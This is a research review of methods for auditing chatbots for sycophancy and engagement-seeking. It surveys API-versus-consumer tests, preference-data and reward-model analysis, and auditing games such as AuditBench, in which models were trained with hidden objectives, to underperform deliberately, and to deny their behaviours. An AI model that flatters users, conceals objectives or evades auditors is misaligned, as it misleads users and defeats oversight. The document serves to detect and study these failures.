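Most auditors send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software query a model directly. Ordinary users use a consumer product, which may add hidden instructions, memory, safety filters and a model router. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested how much sycophancy differs between these two kinds of access. They collected 57,000 responses from four products, using Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. A response counted as sycophantic if, for instance, it softened warranted criticism or sided with both parties to the same dispute.

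ChatGPT's responses were sycophantic in 81.6% of cases through the consumer product and 63.6% through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in the consumer product, by a similar or smaller margin, but DeepSeek was less sycophantic there overall. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 43% of disputes through the consumer product and 82% through the API. So an auditor can't estimate a consumer product's rate by adding a fixed amount to the API result.

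Klem and Peters also adjusted for the sentiment of the prompts, using four classifiers in turn. The results barely changed, which is unsurprising because both interfaces received the same prompts. Klem and Peters did not measure the sentiment of the responses, so their audit cannot show whether the more sycophantic ones were also more cheerful or more intense.

Some differences between interfaces are noise. Encarnación and colleagues put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant, three times in each setting. In one setting, the three answers to a question differed for 21% of the questions on one benchmark. Even so, answers from the two interfaces disagreed with each other 14% to 30% more often than repeated answers from the less consistent interface did. An auditor should therefore score accuracy through the interface that users see, and should keep the web search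 setting fixed, because turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 in October 2025 through an API endpoint that OpenAI says points to the version currently in ChatGPT. They compared their results with those of another team that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August, harmful behaviours such as escalation and reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as protective ones such as pushing back. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. An update to the model could explain the change, but small differences between the two test setups might have contributed.

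Repeated testing can catch such changes. An auditor could send the same prompts every week through the consumer product and the API, and save every answer with its date and settings. The auditor should also add some new prompts each time, in case the developer has trained on the old ones. If the LLM judge changes, the auditor should rescore the saved answers with the new judge, because otherwise a difference in how the two judges score anger could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot's tone.

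Weekly tests will also produce false alarms. Even if the chatbot never changes, 52 independent tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance of producing at least one. Repeating any positive test on fresh prompts removes most false alarms. The auditor should compare each week with the starting point as well, since a rise of 0.2 percentage points a week would be almost invisible from one week to the next but would exceed ten points in a year.

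### Evidence of drift toward outrage

In the most relevant comparison of successive versions, Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to play a trusting user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, signs of mania and speculative theories. Graders rated the strength of each instance of escalation from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the totals per reply. The average was lower for GPT-5, the newer model, than for GPT-4o through both interfaces.

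| | Consumer product | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.73 | 3.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

With only 14 conversations in each condition, these averages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large. The drop came after months of public criticism of GPT-4o, and Kirgis and colleagues see it as evidence that company policy can influence such behaviour. They did not inspect the training, so they can't tell from the drop what OpenAI rewarded.

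Averages over whole conversations also hid changes within them. Some GPT-4o conversations began with calming advice and turned sharply toward escalation after about seven replies. The two models in the consumer product differed little in the first few turns but widely in the second half, so an audit that sent only single questions could have missed most of the difference.

A chatbot can escalate without expressing moral outrage, for example by telling a user that they have discovered a cosmic secret. Scherr's comparison also found that the newer flagship was less positive than GPT-4o, but VADER can't distinguish anger from a sober warning. Neither audit applied a validated measure of outrage to successive versions of a chatbot or compared a model with a known engagement objective to one without it.

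These audits provide no direct evidence that deployed chatbots are drifting toward outrage, and some evidence that one company's chatbot became less prone to emotional escalation between two versions. They can't rule out outrage that appears only with certain users, because none of them compared users with different profiles or histories.

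## Tests that set approval against accuracy

To test whether a model puts approval before accuracy, an auditor needs questions on which the pleasing answer differs from the right one, because a friendlier tone alone does not make an answer wrong. Current chatbots still fail many tests of this kind. An auditor can't identify the cause from a failure alone, but can rule out some explanations by repeating the test on other versions of the model, or with and without a user's history.

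### Asking the same question twice

In the simplest test, an auditor asks a model the same factual question in two ways. The neutral version might be "What is the capital of Australia?" The loaded version adds that the user is fairly sure it is Sydney. The auditor then counts how often the model switches from Canberra, the correct answer, to Sydney.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 neutral questions correctly, but gets only 120 of those 160 right when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of the 40 lost answers would have changed anyway, so the auditor should also repeat the neutral questions. If 8 of the 160 answers change on repetition, the false suggestions account for about 32 changes, or 20% of the 160.

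The auditor should also test true beliefs, because a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score on false ones. The auditor can also attribute the same claim to someone else. If the model switches its answer to Sydney just as often when the user mentions a stranger's guess, it may be responding to any suggestion in the prompt rather than favoring the user's own view. On a hard medical question, it may be reasonable for the model to shift its answer partway toward the view of a user who is a specialist.

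Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did much to establish tests of this kind. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined, on four kinds of writing task. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This is why many researchers suspect that preference training contributes to sycophancy.

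*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief stated in the question from an objection to an answer the model has already given. The study tested 13 public checkpoints from five lineages. Base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint from later in training showed this behaviour. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will keep the answers it is most confident in.

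### Advice without an answer key

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well, and the answers can't be checked in a reference book. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used human judgements as the standard. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. An LLM judge recorded whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed.

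The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the forum posts, in which the poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong and called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

On average, the models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the forum cases and 47% of the harmful ones. For general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so "48% more". This would put the models at about 58% if it is a relative increase, or about 87% if it means percentage points. The chart's bars are labeled as differences from the human rate, which suggests percentage points. The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, must be in percentage points if it includes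 the forum posts, because the human rate for those was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

The 47% figure leaves out answers that took no explicit side, and the median model explicitly took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Explicit endorsements therefore made up roughly 10% of all answers to these statements. This share may understate the problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" answers as approval.

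The forum's verdicts reflect the norms of one online community. The results held up when the team used judgements from paid online workers instead, but agreement among Americans on the internet is still a weaker standard than a verifiable fact, such as the location of Canberra.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read either a supportive or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The supportive version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

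After the live chats, people who had used the supportive chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right than the others on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

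People nevertheless rated the quality of the supportive replies 9–15% higher across the three experiments. In the live chats, they trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer that rewarded high ratings or return visits could therefore make its model more sycophantic without meaning to.

These experiments are good evidence that agreement changes how people see themselves and the chatbot. They are less direct evidence about engagement, because the team asked participants whether they intended to return but did not observe whether they did. The critical chatbot disapproved of what users had done, so the results could reflect a liking for approval, a dislike of criticism, or both. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

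One of the experiments varied tone separately from content. Making a reply warm or machine-like did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right. An auditor who measured only warmth would therefore miss what affected people's judgement. Users are also unlikely to report sycophancy, since participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

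### Comparing a model with itself

A model may disagree with Reddit users simply because its moral standards differ from theirs. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's judgments of the same conduct under two framings. Seven models were first asked to comment on the "narrator" of a forum post, then were sent the same post as though the user had written it.

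In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone they had disliked at college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury toward a conviction. A model called the conduct highly unethical when asked to evaluate the juror, but when replying to the juror directly, it suggested only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

Across 200 posts about personal conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts when it addressed the user, the lowest rate of the seven models. Llama 3.3 had the highest rate, 46.3%. The reverse change was much rarer. When Llama had cleared someone as a narrator, it criticised that person as the user only 4% of the time, and Claude never did, so random variation is not a good explanation for the withheld verdicts.

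However, the two conditions differed both in who was being judged and in whether the prompt asked for an evaluation. The first prompt explicitly asked for one, while the second contained only the post. Some models may have withheld criticism because the second prompt didn't ask for it. An auditor could correct this by ending one version with "Was she wrong?" and the other with "Was I wrong?"

Li and colleagues also tested whether a user's mood affects how often models withhold criticism, using a system message that described how the user had been feeling. The share of withheld criticisms rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for lonely users and 10.3 for distressed ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase ranged from 17 to 25 points across emotions. The researchers interpret a user's emotional state as a sign of vulnerability that suppresses criticism. But joy also raised the share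 by 7.8 points, so much of the effect may come from any mention of feelings, or from any extra information about the user.

In tests on 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, emotional context often led models to take no position instead of agreeing, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. When GPT-4o was told that the user had been angry, the rate at which it replaced disagreement with no stance rose by 63 points, although this figure is based on only about 38 posts. A test that counted only agreement would have missed the change. Taking no position isn't always a fault, since a considerate friend might also wait before criticising someone in distress. An auditor should continue the conversation for a few turns to see whether the model offers the criticism later.

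### Two weeks of history

Most sycophancy tests start with a blank conversation, but many chatbots now keep notes on their users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The team then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

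Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile made from that conversation. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
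| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate of agreement with users rose from 30% to roughly 75%, though its weights had not changed. An auditor who tested it only through a fresh account would have badly underestimated how often it agrees with established users.

The profiles may not be the only cause of the sycophancy, because they came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. Sycophancy also rose, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, when the team filled the context with synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student. Llama's figures are less reliable than the others because it often produced gibberish in long contexts, and the team had to exclude those cases.

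An auditor could separate these explanations by running the test with the user's profile, a stranger's profile and an empty one, all with the same instruction. If all three raise agreement equally, the instruction is probably the cause. The auditor should also use more than ten conflicts, because a few unusual ones could change the result considerably in a set that small.

### Counting engagement hooks

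A model can give a correct answer and still try to prolong the conversation, as companion apps do when users say goodbye. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test for this alongside eight other behaviours:

- flattery
- deferring to a user who is wrong
- claiming emotions
- inventing a personal life
- imitating casual human speech
- speaking as one of "us humans"
- not disclosing that it is an AI to someone who treats it as a person
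- offering itself as a replacement for human relationships

The benchmark has 969 opening messages. People sent 322 of them to ChatGPT, and language models rewrote the others from real messages. Each message comes with a list of behaviours it might provoke, which gives 3,147 checks in total. The team published results for 22 models in May 2026 and later extended them to 26, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks, 13.8%, and Grok-3 failed the most, 67.3%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%.

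The researchers selected messages and checks on which older models had failed, so these figures do not describe ordinary conversation and are more useful for comparing models. Developers could have trained their September 2026 releases on the published messages, so the team also tested models on 229 longer conversations that it had kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, failing 20.1% and 24.0% of the checks, which suggests that their improvement was not limited to the public test.

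An earlier benchmark, *DarkBench* (2025), tests for dark patterns, which are design tricks that benefit a company at its users' expense. Its prompts are synthetic and may resemble real conversations less than EUDAIMONIA's do. Esben Kran and colleagues, who built it, acknowledge that their choice of patterns and prompts may reflect their own assumptions.

### Testing the scoring rules

EUDAIMONIA's rule for engagement hooks is broad. It covers cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence, but also ordinary courtesies like "Feel free to reach out anytime". Because it includes any tactic that extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for, a judge might penalise a useful follow-up question, such as asking a child's weight before suggesting a dose of medicine.

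Model judges apply this rule differently. On the same replies, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged hooks in 49.3% and GPT-5.4 in 79.3%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 19 of 20 replies, while GPT-5.4 agreed with people 57.5% of the time, so the rule seems harder for models to apply than for people.

When Huang and colleagues reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks also changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, though ordinary variation between answers may explain some of those changes. But the models' overall ranking was almost the same under three different judges. An auditor can therefore use one judge to compare two versions of a chatbot, but shouldn't present the resulting rate as a fact about either version.

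Sycophancy scores have a similar weakness. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and argued that the research had not evaluated whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic.

An auditor can check a scoring rule by adding test cases with known features. For example, the auditor could take 50 good answers and make four versions of each: the original, one with a polite sign-off, one with a necessary clarifying question, and one that withholds the last step and promises it in the next message. If the judge applying the rule flags the sign-offs as often as the withheld steps, the auditor should report sign-offs and withheld steps separately.

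If a test counts both sign-offs and withheld information as hooks, its score can improve while the chatbot gets worse. Suppose 30% of a model's replies end with "feel free to reach out" and none withholds anything. An update removes the sign-offs but makes the model withhold the last step in 10% of replies. The share of replies with a hook falls from 30% to 10%, even though withholding the last step is the behaviour that a reward for continued chatting would favour.

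### What a failed test proves

Suppose a chatbot often agrees with the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ends many replies with a hook that invites another message. Training for engagement could have produced both habits, but so could pretraining text, fine-tuning examples or annotators who like agreement. A system prompt could also produce much the same answers with no change in training. Passing the test wouldn't rule out engagement training either, since public benchmarks failed to detect the manipulation that Williams and colleagues had trained into their models.

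Reading the failed answers more closely may not reveal their cause. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. The three kinds describe how a model processes a prompt, not where its training went wrong, but the result suggests that failures that look alike can come from different internal processes.

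Comparing test results under different conditions is more informative.

| Comparison | What a difference points to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and finished model | Something after pretraining | Fine-tuning examples, annotators or an engagement objective |
| Before and after reward-based tuning | The rewards | Whether they came from annotators or users' behaviour |
| Successive releases, with the same prompts and settings | Something the developer changed in the model | Which change mattered |
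| With and without a system prompt | The hidden instructions | Why the model follows them so far |
| With and without memory | The profile or the instruction to use it | Whether training made the model respond to it this way |

Huang and Cai found that sycophancy can rise before any preference training, so a difference from the base model doesn't by itself show that rewards caused it. An auditor also needs the checkpoint from just before reward-based tuning. Some open models are released with this checkpoint, but for a commercial chatbot the auditor would usually have to ask the developer for it.

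Successive releases of a model are easier to obtain. In EUDAIMONIA, Grok's failure rate fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. Huang and colleagues sent the messages without a system prompt, so instructions in the consumer app probably don't explain the drop. xAI probably changed something in the training, but the test can't identify what. Overall scores can also hide changes in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

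Testing both versions with and without memory can narrow the cause further. Suppose the old version accepts users' false beliefs 20% of the time without memory and 30% with it, while the new version does so 21% and 55% of the time. The rate without memory hardly changed, so a general increase in agreeableness is unlikely. The auditor could then give both versions the same saved profile and the same instruction to personalise. If their rates become similar, the company's new way of building or using profiles is probably responsible. If the gap remains, the model itself has changed how it uses information about users.

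These comparisons can't separate the influence of annotators' tastes from that of an engagement metric, because both shape the model through rewards. If the model withholds the last step of its answers more often after reward-based tuning, that would suggest the metric is responsible, but if it only agrees with users more often, either could be the cause.

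## Inspecting preference data, reward models and weights

An auditor with access to a chatbot's training material can look for the cause of its answers. The ratings show which answers people preferred, the reward model shows how training turned those ratings into scores, and the weights show what changed in the chatbot as a result.

### Describing what raters favoured

A preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, too many to read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses such data into a short list of rules. A language model reads each pair of answers and the rater's choice, then proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method then merges similar rules, tests how often each one matches the rater's choice, and keeps the best.

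As a test, the researchers reversed the labels in a set of 648 comparisons, so that the answers people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed choices without any rules, and 61% when it followed rules extracted from the other half of the data. The rules therefore capture some of the pattern in the choices, but they miss a lot.

Findeis and colleagues also tested individual rules on about 13,000 human choices from three public datasets. A rule favouring overly long answers matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, and one favouring numbered lists matched 62%. Chatbot Arena raters usually rejected vague answers.

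In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse the differences between paired answers instead of asking a model to explain each choice. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder represents each difference using about four features from a list of 32. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

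| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and omits criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids inflammatory language | +9 |
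| Reddit | Offers anecdotes and encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

These results show no sign that raters generally prefer outrage, and PRISM's raters preferred the opposite. Preferences also depended on the source of the ratings. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators marked them down. An auditor therefore can't assume that a company's ratings resemble those in a public dataset.

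The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so a few readable traits accounted for about two-thirds of its improvement over chance.

However, this method does not measure accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results can show that raters liked confident answers, but not whether those answers were true. To audit accuracy, an auditor would need to fact-check a sample of the pairs and add correctness to the regression as another feature.

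Both methods find correlations, so a rater who seems to like lists may really like the thorough answers that tend to contain them. Changing the data and retraining the reward model gives stronger evidence. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which raters had mostly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss on other tests. An auditor could do the same with pairs in which the more flattering answer won.

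### When the data look harmless

Preference data can also make a model sycophantic without containing any visible sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data. The rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

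An LLM judge labeled 5.9% of the preferred answers as agreeing with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. An auditor reading this data would have expected sycophancy to fall.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. For nearly half the pairs, the developers had automatically marked an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate well.

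Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs from roughly 260,000, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but sycophancy did not fall. An auditor should therefore ask which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, and test those models too. The result also weakens the common inference that sycophancy appearing during preference training comes from users' clicks or annotators' tastes, since no person chose between the answers in those automatically labelled pairs.

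### Testing a reward model with matched answers

An auditor with access to the reward model can measure directly which traits it rewards by writing several answers to one question that differ in a single trait, then comparing their scores. If the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, one answer might correctly say there is no good evidence that it does, and another might say that it does. The auditor could then write calm and agitated versions of each, with and without praise for the user, and with an ending that either closes the conversation or promises a surprising fact next time.

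Suppose that, averaged over many questions, being correct adds 0.4 to the score, praise adds 0.3, the promise adds 0.2 and agitation adds nothing. Although correctness has the largest single effect, a false answer with both praise and the promise would outscore a plain correct one by 0.1 if the effects are additive. They may not be, so the auditor should score such combinations directly.

Reward models use different scales, so a score gap of 0.3 may be large in one and trivial in another. Dividing each gap by the same model's gap between correct and incorrect answers makes the results comparable. Rewriting an answer to make it agitated may also make it longer or more polished, which could affect its score. To control for this, the same language model can rewrite every version, including the calm one, to about the same length.

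Matched answers would also help distinguish a reward for agreement from a reward for warmth, which Shapira and colleagues' test could not do. If Meta's heart-reaction model had been tested with matched answers before anyone trained a chatbot on it, the test would probably have revealed the extra reward for saying goodbye.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that stand in for human judges and found that they favoured length, heavy structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy in ways that did not match people's preferences. A reward model can therefore favour flattery more than its raters did. Further training on contrasting examples reduced the mismatch, though the tests covered only single questions in English.

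*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, invented supporting details and redundant whitespace to the list, and argues that correcting one bias can push optimisation towards another. For instance, if a developer penalises flattery, the next model may earn its reward by writing longer answers. An auditor checking such a fix should rerun the tests for every trait, not just the one the developer corrected.

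Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its bias may come from that model rather than from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in their values because the underlying models did. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. An auditor could test for this by training two reward models on the same ratings, each from a different starting model. If only one of them scores flattery higher, that bias probably didn't come from the ratings.

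Matched answers test only the traits an auditor thinks of. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose score depends on features that a language model can label, such as ethical considerations or structured calculation and programming. An auditor could look through the labels for traits to test, but most companies' reward models do not have this design.

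### Estimating the reward from the weights

If the reward model is missing, an auditor with both the tuned model and the base policy can estimate the reward for any answer, even one that neither model wrote. The estimate is the log ratio, which is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens under the tuned model minus the same sum under the base policy.

Suppose the log ratios for four answers to one question are as follows.

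| | Calm | Agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| False | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Correct answers score 0.8 higher than false ones, and agitated answers score 0.4 higher than calm ones. Tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer over an equally agitated false one by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and the odds of an agitated answer over an equally accurate calm one by about 1.5. The auditor can conclude that tuning favoured correctness twice as strongly as agitation, in log-odds, without knowing the optimisation pressure, β.

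With many questions, a regression does the same job:

log ratio = constant for the prompt + *a* × correctness + *b* × predicted engagement + *c* × length + error.

To predict engagement, the auditor could train a model on conversation logs to estimate the chance that a user replies. A positive *b* means that tuning favoured engaging answers more than their accuracy and length explain. The developer may not have rewarded engagement, however, because annotators may like the same answers. The auditor could add a prediction of annotators' choices to the regression, but if the two predictions have a correlation of 0.9, separating their effects requires about five times as many answers as it would if they were uncorrelated.

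Small changes add up over long answers and can distort the estimate. A shift of 0.01 per token becomes 5 over 500 tokens, which is enough to hide the differences in the table. Comparing answers of equal length avoids this problem. The estimate also requires the base policy to be the version from just before reward-based tuning. If the company generates several answers and shows users the most engaging one, the estimate misses that selection because it doesn't change the weights.

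*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that rewards computed from a language model's probabilities generalise less well than those from a purpose-built reward model, especially on unfamiliar text. The auditor should therefore use answers that resemble the chatbot's own.

Even an accurate log ratio can suggest a preference that nobody had. Blank and colleagues point out that when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio between those two models. A regression on OLMo 3 might then correctly find that tuning favoured sycophancy, even though the developers were only trying to reward the better model's answers.

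### Reconstructing the reward from answers alone

An auditor who has only the two models' answers, without token probabilities, can use inverse reinforcement learning. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) was an early attempt to apply it to language models. It treated a tuned model's answers as an expert's demonstrations and searched for a reward that would explain them.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score one answer from the tuned model above several from its baseline, all to the same prompt. With ideal training, the network's scores would equal the log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt, so the choice of baseline matters just as much here.

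The reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every setting tested. When the team trained new models on the reconstructed reward, their win rates against the original tuned models were within two points of 50%. The team then split the reconstructed reward into readable features, found those responsible for reward hacking, and used them to identify hacked answers with over 90% precision.

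This is more detailed than Bou and colleagues' attempt to recover a reward for low toxicity, but it depends on knowing what to look for. Beigi and colleagues began with examples of the reward hacking they wanted to explain, in settings that involved an artificial reward, long-winded answers and excessive refusals. An auditor looking for the influence of engagement would need examples of answers that had earned a high reward for the wrong reason.

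### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

The methods so far assume that an auditor has a suspicion to test. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective or behaviour and ask investigators to find it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found that a model had a hidden objective to exploit its reward. In another game that year, investigators could not identify deliberately underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone.

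Games with human players are slow, and the same people can't play twice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, deferring to them when they were wrong and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

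| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read the model's internal activations did worse than the three aids in the table. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confessing. The agent may be part of the reason, because it often had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read summaries describing how one model grew more cheerful as a conversation went on, but it called this sycophancy.

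The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary chat, because the models with those traits showed them in most conversations. It identified deference in only 17 of 64 runs using chat alone, but in 41 when it could also read transcripts of long test conversations from a separate tool.

The most useful result for an engagement audit comes from models that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. But when the agent had such a model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in up to 15 of 16 runs. The same method might expose a chatbot that flatters only certain users, even if the auditor would not have guessed which ones.

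Finding a behaviour is still easier than identifying its cause. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted all 14 behaviours by training models on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, so an auditor who found the flattery and attributed it to an engagement reward would have been wrong. This narrow training may also leave clearer traces than the long, varied training of a commercial model.

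### Tracking sycophancy inside a model

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure how strongly a trait is present in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. As Lambert explains, the vector for a trait is the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model for the trait, and can add it to the activations to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait.

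Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations for flattering answers average (4, 1) and those for plain answers average (1, −3), the difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. An answer whose activation differs from the overall average by (2, 2) then scores (3 × 2 + 4 × 2)/5 = 2.8 for flattery. An auditor could give the same texts to successive versions of a model and see whether the score rises.

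The texts must be the same because their subject matter affects the activations much more than the trait does. When Jain and colleagues put a model under different kinds of social pressure, the activations for two kinds of sycophancy in the same situation had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The difference became visible only after they subtracted the activation for a neutral version of each situation.

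Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a similar vector to look for the origin of sycophancy in three open models. They first tested whether adding the vector changed the models' behaviour. It raised the sycophancy of SmolLM3's answers from 23 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, but hardly changed OLMo 3's answers.

The team then used the vectors to score the training data. Fine-tuning examples and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three models, but each model saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Before preference training began, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after it on three sycophancy benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

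That seems too strong for OLMo 3, the model in which Blank and colleagues saw sycophancy more than double during preference training. On Yang's most comparable test, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. But that test used increasingly forceful rebuttals on maths and medical questions, while Blank's used one short objection to multiple-choice questions. A test on which a model already gives way 60% of the time may be poor at detecting a further increase. The scores for the training data have weaknesses too. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three models, and in preference training models are trained on that difference. The highest-scoring datasets were also full of words such as "glad" and "fun", so the vector may partly measure cheerfulness.

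Yang's results also show that a rise in sycophancy does not necessarily indicate an engagement reward. The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an objective much closer to accuracy than to engagement.

Later work weakens the case for locating sycophancy in any single vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that existing vectors for other personas could reduce sycophancy about as well as a vector built to reduce it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model that represents a concept and one that relies on it. A reward model may need to detect that an answer agrees with the user to avoid rewarding the agreement, so a strong internal signal for agreement is not a fault in itself.

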